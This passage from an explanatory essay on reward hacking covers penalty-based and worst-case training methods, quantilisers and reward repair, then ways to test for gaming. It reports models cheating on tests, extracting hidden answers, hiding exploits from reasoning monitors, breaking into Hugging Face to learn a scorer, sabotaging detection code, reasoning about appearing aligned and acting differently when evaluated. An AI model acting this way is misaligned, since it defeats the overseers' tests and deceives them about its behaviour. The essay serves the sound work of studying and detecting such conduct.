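It would still need r, which it could estimate by having nurses judge a sample of ordinary afternoons. But the base policy suggests comedy clips only 2% of the time, so a sample of 50 afternoons may well include none. If so, the measured correlation between the other two suggestions would be exactly 1, and the formula would set the penalty to zero.

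The bound also doesn't always guarantee an improvement, even when one is possible. For any r, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where some policy is better than the base policy on both rewards but the guarantee never rises above zero. An agent that follows the guarantee strictly then stays with the base policy. Weaker proxies also have a lower maximum guarantee, even though the formula divides by r. For a given χ², the largest gain it can guarantee at r = 0.3 is about a quarter of the largest at r = 0.88.

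### Counting the situations an agent reaches

The usual penalty in chatbot training compares how the two policies choose actions in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare the policies' *occupancy measures*, which record how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less.

Small differences in action can add up. Suppose a friend phones the woman every day but stops for good the first time she doesn't answer. The assistant talks her out of answering on average one day in 1,000 under the base policy, and one day in 50 under the new policy. On any one day, the two policies nearly always act alike. After 200 days, the chance that the friend is still phoning is 82% under the base policy and 2% under the new one.

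In a more serious example, a policy trained to treat a simulated diabetes patient gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, because the proxy includes the cost of treatment. Its actions stay close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty based only on actions can almost never guarantee an improvement in true reward, whatever its form or scaling.

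They tested both kinds of penalty on traffic control, glucose control and three other tasks. In one, an agent sets lockdown rules during a pandemic, and the proxy leaves out their political cost. In another, a robot waters tomatoes on a grid, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. In the last, a chatbot is trained with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one in place of the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), using the best version and strength of each penalty.

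| Task | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as for actions | not run |

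Without a penalty, every agent gamed its proxy. Penalising actions made almost no difference in the pandemic task and didn't help the diabetes patient, while penalising occupancy helped in all four tasks where the two penalties differ. The penalties are identical for the chatbot because its training treats each answer as a single decision. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ as developers train models on long conversations and tool use, and an assistant that spends months with one person is an extreme case.

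These results are for the best penalty strength, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true reward. However, the χ² and occupancy penalties worked across a wider range of strengths, which would help a company that had to guess the right one. Occupancy is also harder to measure than action probabilities, so the method has to train a second network to tell the new policy's situations from the base policy's. It then relies on that network's estimate of how much more common each situation has become.

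### Preparing for the worst plausible score

Laidlaw's method optimises one score minus a penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (April 2026) describes a method that uses the set of all reward functions whose correlation with the proxy is r under the base policy. It trains the agent to maximise its score under whichever function in that set rates its behaviour lowest.

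This sounds impossible to compute, since there are infinitely many such functions, but the worst one has an exact formula. If m is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the worst-case true gain, also in standard deviations, is

r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²)

The term −m² makes this more precise than Laidlaw's bound. In the three-suggestion example, it gives exactly the actual changes in the table above, because only two reward functions have the right average, spread and correlation, and the true one happens to be the less favourable at each of those values of b. One of the two makes the clips the worst suggestion and the other makes them by far the best. The policy with the best worst case therefore mixes suggestions, choosing the friend 95.5% of the time and the clips 4.5%. Its true value is 0.878, slightly above the 0.862 reached with the KL penalty at its best setting.

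The researchers compared their method with Laidlaw's on the same five tasks. Their base figures differ from Laidlaw's, so the numbers below can be compared only with one another. The last two columns give the worst-case gain in standard deviations, excluding states that the base policy never visits.

| Task | Base policy | Laidlaw's method | Worst-case method | Worst case, Laidlaw's | Worst case, new |
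|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The new method had the better worst case in every task. Measured by the true reward, it did better on the pandemic and glucose tasks and worse on the other three. This is a normal trade-off, since an agent that prepares for a poor proxy gains less when the proxy turns out to be fairly good. Laidlaw's method did worse than the base policy on the pandemic task here but better than it in the original paper, so its results seem sensitive to how people run it.

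All the worst-case figures are negative. The base policy's worst case is exactly 0, because every candidate function gives it an average of 0. By this criterion alone, the company would do better to leave the assistant untrained. However, the true rewards in these tasks were much more favourable than the worst case, which is taken over a set that includes very strange reward functions.

A second version of the method allows only weighted sums of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. This removes most of the strange functions, and the worst case became positive in the two tasks tested, at +0.20 for traffic and +0.65 for the pandemic. When the worst case could also use features of the true reward that the proxy had left out, such as commuting time and political cost, it fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The protection therefore depended on listing the right features.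 However, the worst-case weights are readable, so a designer can use them to see which features an agent could exploit.

Choosing r also remains difficult. If r is too low, the agent prepares for absurd reward functions and achieves little, and if it is too high, the agent relies too heavily on the proxy. The researchers tried several values and kept the policy with the best worst-case performance. They suggest starting with a moderate r when the true value is unknown.

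A developer can apply the same caution with less compute by using a group of reward models, or *ensemble*, and either taking the lowest of their scores or penalising disagreement between them. In the chatbot task, an ensemble raised true reward from 15.97 to 16.12, a smaller gain than either of the other methods achieved. The developer can also use the ensemble as the proxy while penalising distance from the base policy. In 2024, Alexandre Ramé and colleagues instead averaged the parameters of several reward models into one model, which reduces the effect of each model's quirks and takes no more compute to run than a single reward model.

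### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor proposed a simpler limit in 2016, called a *quantiliser*. It ranks the base policy's possible actions by proxy score, takes the top fraction q, and picks from that group at random in proportion to the base probabilities. With q = 0.1, the assistant could draw 1,000 suggestions from the base policy, keep the 100 with the highest scores, and choose one at random.

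The guarantee takes two steps to prove. Inside the top fraction, the quantiliser divides each action's base probability by q, and outside it the probability becomes zero. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely:

P_new(a) ≤ P_base(a) / q

Let c(a) be the harm that action a causes, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base policy

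Suppose one in 10,000 of the base policy's suggestions does 1,000 points of harm and the rest do none. The base policy's expected harm is then 0.1 points per suggestion. With q = 0.1, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most ten times that, or 1 point per suggestion, and it reaches this limit if the proxy ranks every harmful suggestion in the top tenth. A maximiser might choose a harmful suggestion every time and do 1,000 points of harm with each.

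The bound requires no estimate of r and no list of harmful actions or kinds of harm, so it covers harms that nobody has thought of. It holds even if the proxy is worthless or deliberately misleading. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, with n in place of 1/q, because the chosen answer can't do more harm than all n draws together. That guarantee is of little use when n is 60,000, as in Gao and colleagues' largest test.

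For Gans's suggestions, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 chooses from a group containing all the clips and enough of the friend to make up a tenth of the base probability. The assistant then suggests the friend 80% of the time and the clips 20%, for an average true value of 0.80, compared with 0.743 under the base policy. With q = 0.5 the average rises to 0.88, because the clips make up only 4% of the group. With q = 0.05 it falls to 0.70. A smaller q means harder optimisation, so the quantiliser has a turning point too, but the damage is limited even if the company misses that point.

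The guarantee weakens quickly when the assistant makes many separate choices. Suppose one kind of suggestion harms her only if she hears it three evenings in a row. The base policy makes it one evening in 100, so the harm occurs once in a million three-evening periods. A quantiliser that chooses afresh each evening with q = 0.1 could make that suggestion one evening in ten, and the harm would occur once in 1,000 periods, a thousandfold increase. Ranking whole three-evening plans and drawing from the best tenth would again limit the increase to tenfold. But a year-long plan contains so many choices that the company could hardly sample and score enough plans to find one much better than average.

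### Repairing the score

The methods so far leave the faulty score as it is. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's score but learn a correction to it:

repaired reward = original reward + g(state, action, next state)

The correction g starts at zero. The procedure trains a policy on the current reward, and a person then compares recordings of that policy with recordings of the base policy. A neural network adjusts g to fit these comparisons, and the cycle repeats. The comparisons concentrate on whatever the agent is currently exploiting, whereas a reward model learned from scratch has to capture everything that matters.

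A comparison can usually be explained in two ways. Suppose the comedy day scores 0.73, an ordinary day under the base policy scores 0.52, and a nurse prefers the ordinary day. Subtracting 0.3 from the comedy day would fit her answer, and so would adding 0.3 to the ordinary day. The training therefore minimises

errors in predicting the preferences + λ₁ × correction² on both recordings, where the original score agreed with the person + λ₂ × correction² on the preferred recording, where it disagreed

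The second term keeps the score unchanged where it already works. The third penalises raising the ordinary day's score, so the network mostly lowers the comedy day's score instead. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose this because most known cases of gaming come from proxies that score something too highly. When they used only the first term, the repaired score started to reward the base policy's mistakes. Both λ₁ and λ₂ shrink over time, so the network can eventually correct scores that are too low, such as the funeral's.

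The theoretical guarantee is modest. If the trained policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the base policy. The proof assumes that the judge compares every possible pair of recordings, never makes a mistake, and ranks recordings by how much worse their decisions are than the best available ones. A second theorem limits the total loss during learning, but it covers a version with extra exploration that the researchers didn't test.

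The experiments covered the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks, with three runs of each method. A program generated the preferences from the true reward, with some noise. After two corrections, the repair method did much better than every alternative except in traffic, where it matched a reward learned from scratch. By the end, it equalled or beat every alternative, including Laidlaw's penalties, in all four tasks, and its policies outperformed the base policies. It still matched or beat the alternatives when the base policy was a randomly initialised network, which suggests that a poor base policy can be a useful comparison. In the glucose task, though, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse.

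Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automate the patching that Soares thought would never end. Their results suggest that a few patches can be enough in a simulator with a limited number of exploits, when the judge recognises each one. They don't test whether people would recognise the exploits. A nurse who finds a flattering assistant charming will prefer its recordings, so the repair will leave the flattery uncorrected or even reward it. The agent must also misbehave before anyone can correct it. This harms no one when a simulated driver waits on an on-ramp, but the woman would have to live through the comedy week before the proxy could be repaired.

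### When the best outcomes are unfamiliar

Most of these methods need an acceptable base policy. A quantiliser multiplies the base policy's harm, and ten times a barely tolerable harm is intolerable. Beating the base policy also means little if that policy neglects the woman. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that when the base policy is poor, a strong penalty keeps the agent close to the policy's faults, while a weak one lets the agent game the score. Their method avoids this by changing the score, but it is still guaranteed only to match the base policy.

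All these methods except the quantiliser also need examples that reveal the proxy's fault. If the data include no comedy afternoons, the correlation looks perfect, and comparisons that don't expose the fault can't be used to correct it.

The penalties sacrifice the most true reward when the best behaviour is unlike the base policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues report that the best occupancy penalty achieved about 84% of the possible improvement in traffic and 86% in glucose control, but only 21% in the pandemic, measured against training on the true reward. A good lockdown policy may be very different from what governments did, and the penalty discourages unfamiliar behaviour even when it is better.

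Moving to the supported flat in another city could be the best thing that ever happened to the woman. If the base policy suggests such a move once in 10,000 times and the move is worth 50 points to her, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 suggests it at most once in 1,000 times, so she gains at most 0.05 points from it on average. If the base policy never suggests the move, neither will the quantiliser, and Laidlaw's bound doesn't apply to any policy that suggests it. The company could add the move to the base policy by hand, but it can do this only for options somebody has already thought of.

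## Testing whether a learned value is being gamed

Suppose the company has trained its home assistant and hires an inspector to find out whether the assistant games its score. A high score isn't evidence either way, because both good behavior and gaming would raise it, so the inspector has to compare the score with something else.

### Hold back an independent measure

The inspector first needs a measure of good days that played no part in training. A nurse could visit on randomly chosen days, talk to the woman and her daughter, and judge the past week without seeing the sensor data or the score. A second smile detector would be cheaper but useless, because it would give the comedy afternoons high scores too.

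The assistant must also be unable to tamper with the measure. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a small test environment for studying how models learn to cheat, recommends keeping the program that checks solutions where the model can't edit it, watching for changes to files, and penalising any model that alters a test. It also recommends filtering hacks out of the example solutions that models imitate before reinforcement learning.

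A held-back measure loses its independence if the company keeps using it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, and the nurse's average rating of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The version with the highest rating will look about 0.56 points better than it is. Having the nurse rate a fresh set of visits after the choice would remove this exaggeration.

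### Track the correlation during training

The company should apply both measures to samples of the assistant's behavior at each stage of training and calculate the correlation between the measures. An inspector can do the same later with saved versions of the assistant.

This can reveal the turning point. For policies that balance the score against a KL penalty as well as possible, with b for how hard the company optimises,

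rate of change of average true value as b rises = covariance of proxy and true value among the current policy's outputs

Average true value therefore peaks when the correlation reaches zero. Gans's three suggestions for an idle afternoon show this:

| b | Average true value | Correlation among current suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.743 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.857 | 0.35 |
| 29 | 0.862 | about 0 |
| 100 | 0.784 | −1.00 |

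Measuring the correlation only before training would have missed this decline. Real training follows the formula only roughly.

### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, recorded both quantities while training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy deliberately ignored whether the answers were right. It measured how far an answer exceeded the original model's average on three features, in standard deviations and with a cap of 3 on each:

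proxy = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

The true reward, which they recorded but didn't train on, was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. During training, the proxy rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. On 320 test questions, the model changed as follows:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 50.0% | 7.2% |
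| Questions answered at all | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Average number of citations | 0.06 | 0.61 |

The flat true reward hides most of this damage. The original model got 50% of the questions right and 40% wrong, for an average reward of 0.10. The trained model got 7.2% right and 3.7% wrong, for an average of about 0.04. Because a model that guesses and one that rarely answers score almost the same, an inspector should ask for separate counts of right, wrong and missing answers.

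Sahoo and Shenk tracked the training with two measures. One was the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over a moving window of 128 answers. It stayed near zero and ended at −0.02. In a window that small, chance alone often produces correlations as large as 0.17 in either direction, so the dips below zero mean little.

The other measure was the *Regret Gap*:

Regret Gap = rise in proxy − α × rise in true reward

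Here α describes how the two rewards moved together during the first tenth of training, when the researchers assumed that both were improving in step. The gap ended at about 1.1, meaning that the proxy had gained about 1.1 points without a matching gain in true reward. But the assumption looks wrong for this run, because accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476. Using early training as the standard therefore requires checking that both rewards were improving then.

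Two other diagnostics failed. A score for how lawyerly an answer looked depended almost entirely on length. Training pushed answers to the maximum length, so nearly all of them got the same high score. A check for properly formed case names accepted all 12 it found. They included "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times, and somebody would have to look it up in a database to verify it.

The model probably stopped answering because it ran out of room. Each response was limited to 256 tokens and had to end with a yes or no. The proxy rewarded length up to about 308 words, which wouldn't fit, so the responses grew until the limit cut off the answer. Sahoo and Shenk also offer a proof that never answering is optimal under such a proxy, but it shows only that leaving out the answer doesn't lower the score if the rest of the text stays the same. They couldn't tell whether the model had learned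 to avoid committing itself or had just run out of room. Testing it with a higher limit would help distinguish the two.

The study used one model, one random seed and one set of weights for the three features. When the trained model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, up from 56%, but that figure is based on only about 35 answers. On the smaller test set, only one of its five answers was right. The proxy was also poor from the start, so the study is less informative about scores that work at first and fail later, like those in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

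### Search for implausibly high scores

Under the company's first formula, a perfect score of 1.0 requires the woman to smile through every waking minute, which nobody does even on a good day. An inspector can have a program search for the sensor readings and simulated days with the highest scores, then examine any that score higher than the best day a nurse has approved.

Developers of language models now use agents for this kind of search. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes an agent whose only job was to look for leaked solutions and other weaknesses in programming environments. The developers fixed what it found and reran it until it could no longer find a working exploit in any environment.

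A clean result means that this particular searcher found no exploit, but the model in training may still find one. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that developers who had audited their environments before a run still merged 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during training. Some fixes repaired broken tasks, and others closed leaks. One environment had revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another had left the published solution in the project's history.

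### Make the signals disagree

If two signals always agreed in training, the inspector has to make them conflict to tell which one the agent follows, as the HappyFaces benchmark does with words and facial expressions. To test the home assistant, the inspector could have a friend phone while the woman is laughing at her favourite programme. An assistant that has learned to value company will tell her about the call, while one that has learned to value smiles may let it ring.

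In programming, researchers can make the tests conflict with the stated problem by altering them to be incorrect. Jose and Stastny (2026) did this with 103 problems in *Shallow Beliefs*. A program that solves the stated problem fails the altered tests, so a pass is strong evidence of gaming.

The inspector should also vary the instructions. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each exploit comes with a checker it can fool, and another checker is meant to be secure. After training on some of the exploits, Qwen models used exploits they hadn't been trained on more often only when explicitly asked to hack, while GPT-OSS models did so whether or not they were asked. An inspector who tried only explicit requests would miss this difference.

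### Examine the highest-scoring behaviour

People should also read what the agent did in the cases where it scored highest, because successful gaming tends to be concentrated there, while random samples contain mostly ordinary behaviour. For the home assistant, the inspector could rank conversations by score and start with those whose scores rose most since the last version.

Developers often have a language model judge whether an agent succeeded, because people can't read everything. Suppose the assistant tells the woman that it has ordered her pills, but the pharmacy's system rejected the order. The judge may count this as a success because of the polite confirmation. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* that such false passes matter more than a judge's overall accuracy. A false pass can put a broken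 agent into use, while a false fail usually only leads to another attempt.

Quinn and colleagues took a set of attempts whose real outcomes they knew, and had a program repeatedly rewrite the judge's criteria until its verdicts matched those outcomes better. On customer-service tasks, the rate of false passes fell from 17.3% with a general-purpose judge to 11.5%. This is a reduction of about a third, though they describe it as roughly half. The difference came from only three attempts. All three favoured the new criteria, but by chance alone all three would favour the same judge a quarter of the time. Overall agreement with the real outcomes didn't improve significantly. The same small model served as both agent and judge, and judges tend to favour their own output.

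Anyone who tests with such a judge should compare its verdicts with people's on a sample of cases. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calibrates its judge this way, but its method relies on only a few examples because real cases of gaming are expensive to collect.

A judge also stops being independent once developers train against it. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, monitors that read a model's written reasoning detect gaming in programming tasks better than monitors that see only its actions. But when researchers trained models against such a monitor, the models could learn to keep using the exploit without mentioning it in their reasoning. An inspector should therefore ask which monitors the developers used in training and use a different one.

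### When cheating distorts the measurement

Gaming can also make it hard to measure a system's capability. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate work designed to reveal the hidden tests.

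| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Whether a model is judged able to do long tasks at least half the time can depend on how evaluators score cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten such tasks, solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if evaluators count cheating as failure, 50% if they drop those four tasks, and 70% if they count cheating as success.

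None of the scoring rules shows what the model would have done if it couldn't cheat. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task, and counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Dropping the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied, along with the general trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. It also warns that the wording of prompts and tasks can change how often a model cheats.

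Agents can target the scoring system itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they seemed to do this mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Whether gaming spreads to other behaviour

An inspector who finds gaming in one task also needs to know whether to expect trouble in others. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which tested this. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, through either invented documents or its instructions. They then trained it in programming environments that Anthropic had used for its real models and where such cheating was possible.

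The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in unrelated tests. When researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to weaken the code in 12% of cases. When they asked about its goals, roughly half of its responses included reasoning about appearing aligned while pursuing something else.

Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts improved the model's behaviour in chats, but the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent. Preventing the model from cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable all worked better. The last method, *inoculation prompting*, reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated almost constantly. This is probably because the model no longer learned to associate cheating with breaking rules.

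Anthropic's models and training environments aren't public, so other researchers have tried to reproduce the effect with open ones. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four models at the UK AI Security Institute. All four learned to cheat when their instructions described the exploits, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the main experiments, the worst model misbehaved in 12.8% of cases on average, mostly because of one test in which it framed a colleague for wrongdoing 65% of the time. The researchers also had to correct the original judging method, which had counted gibberish and confusion from small models as misbehaviour. Inoculation prompting had no clear benefit.

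Jose and Stastny found a stronger effect in Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Misbehaviour in other tests increased only in runs where the model learned to cheat. Inoculation prompting reduced it to about the level of models that had never learned to cheat. The wider effect therefore seems real but dependent on the model and the training, and nobody has established exactly what determines it.

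*Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide this kind of misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it.

### What a passed test establishes

If the inspector examines 300 randomly chosen days and finds no gaming, the true rate is probably below 1% of days, because a rate of 1% would produce 300 clean days only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the inspector would notice only half of the cases, the limit rises to 2%. These limits apply only to days like those in the sample, so they don't cover the supported flat in another city or an assistant that can recognise an inspection.

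Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they are being tested. In an experiment on one of their misbehaving models, Golechha and colleagues found that prompts mentioning an evaluation reduced misbehaviour more than prompts asking the model to behave well. They aren't confident in the result, which rests on small samples. An inspector could still hide a test among ordinary conversations and compare the model's behaviour there with its behaviour when told it is being tested.

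A model can also pass tests of what it believes without behaving as those beliefs suggest. Jose and Stastny tried to inoculate their model by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating on tests as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described such cheating favourably, defended this view in debates and approved of its own hacks. Yet once it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more widely than models that had never seen the documents, although an inspector who relied on interviews would have expected the opposite. On a scale where higher is worse, its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

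METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were fairly easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI could also have detected worse ones. METR would worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. To tell whether a model has fewer faults or just hides them better, an inspector needs both the finished model and its training records, including which monitors the developers trained against.
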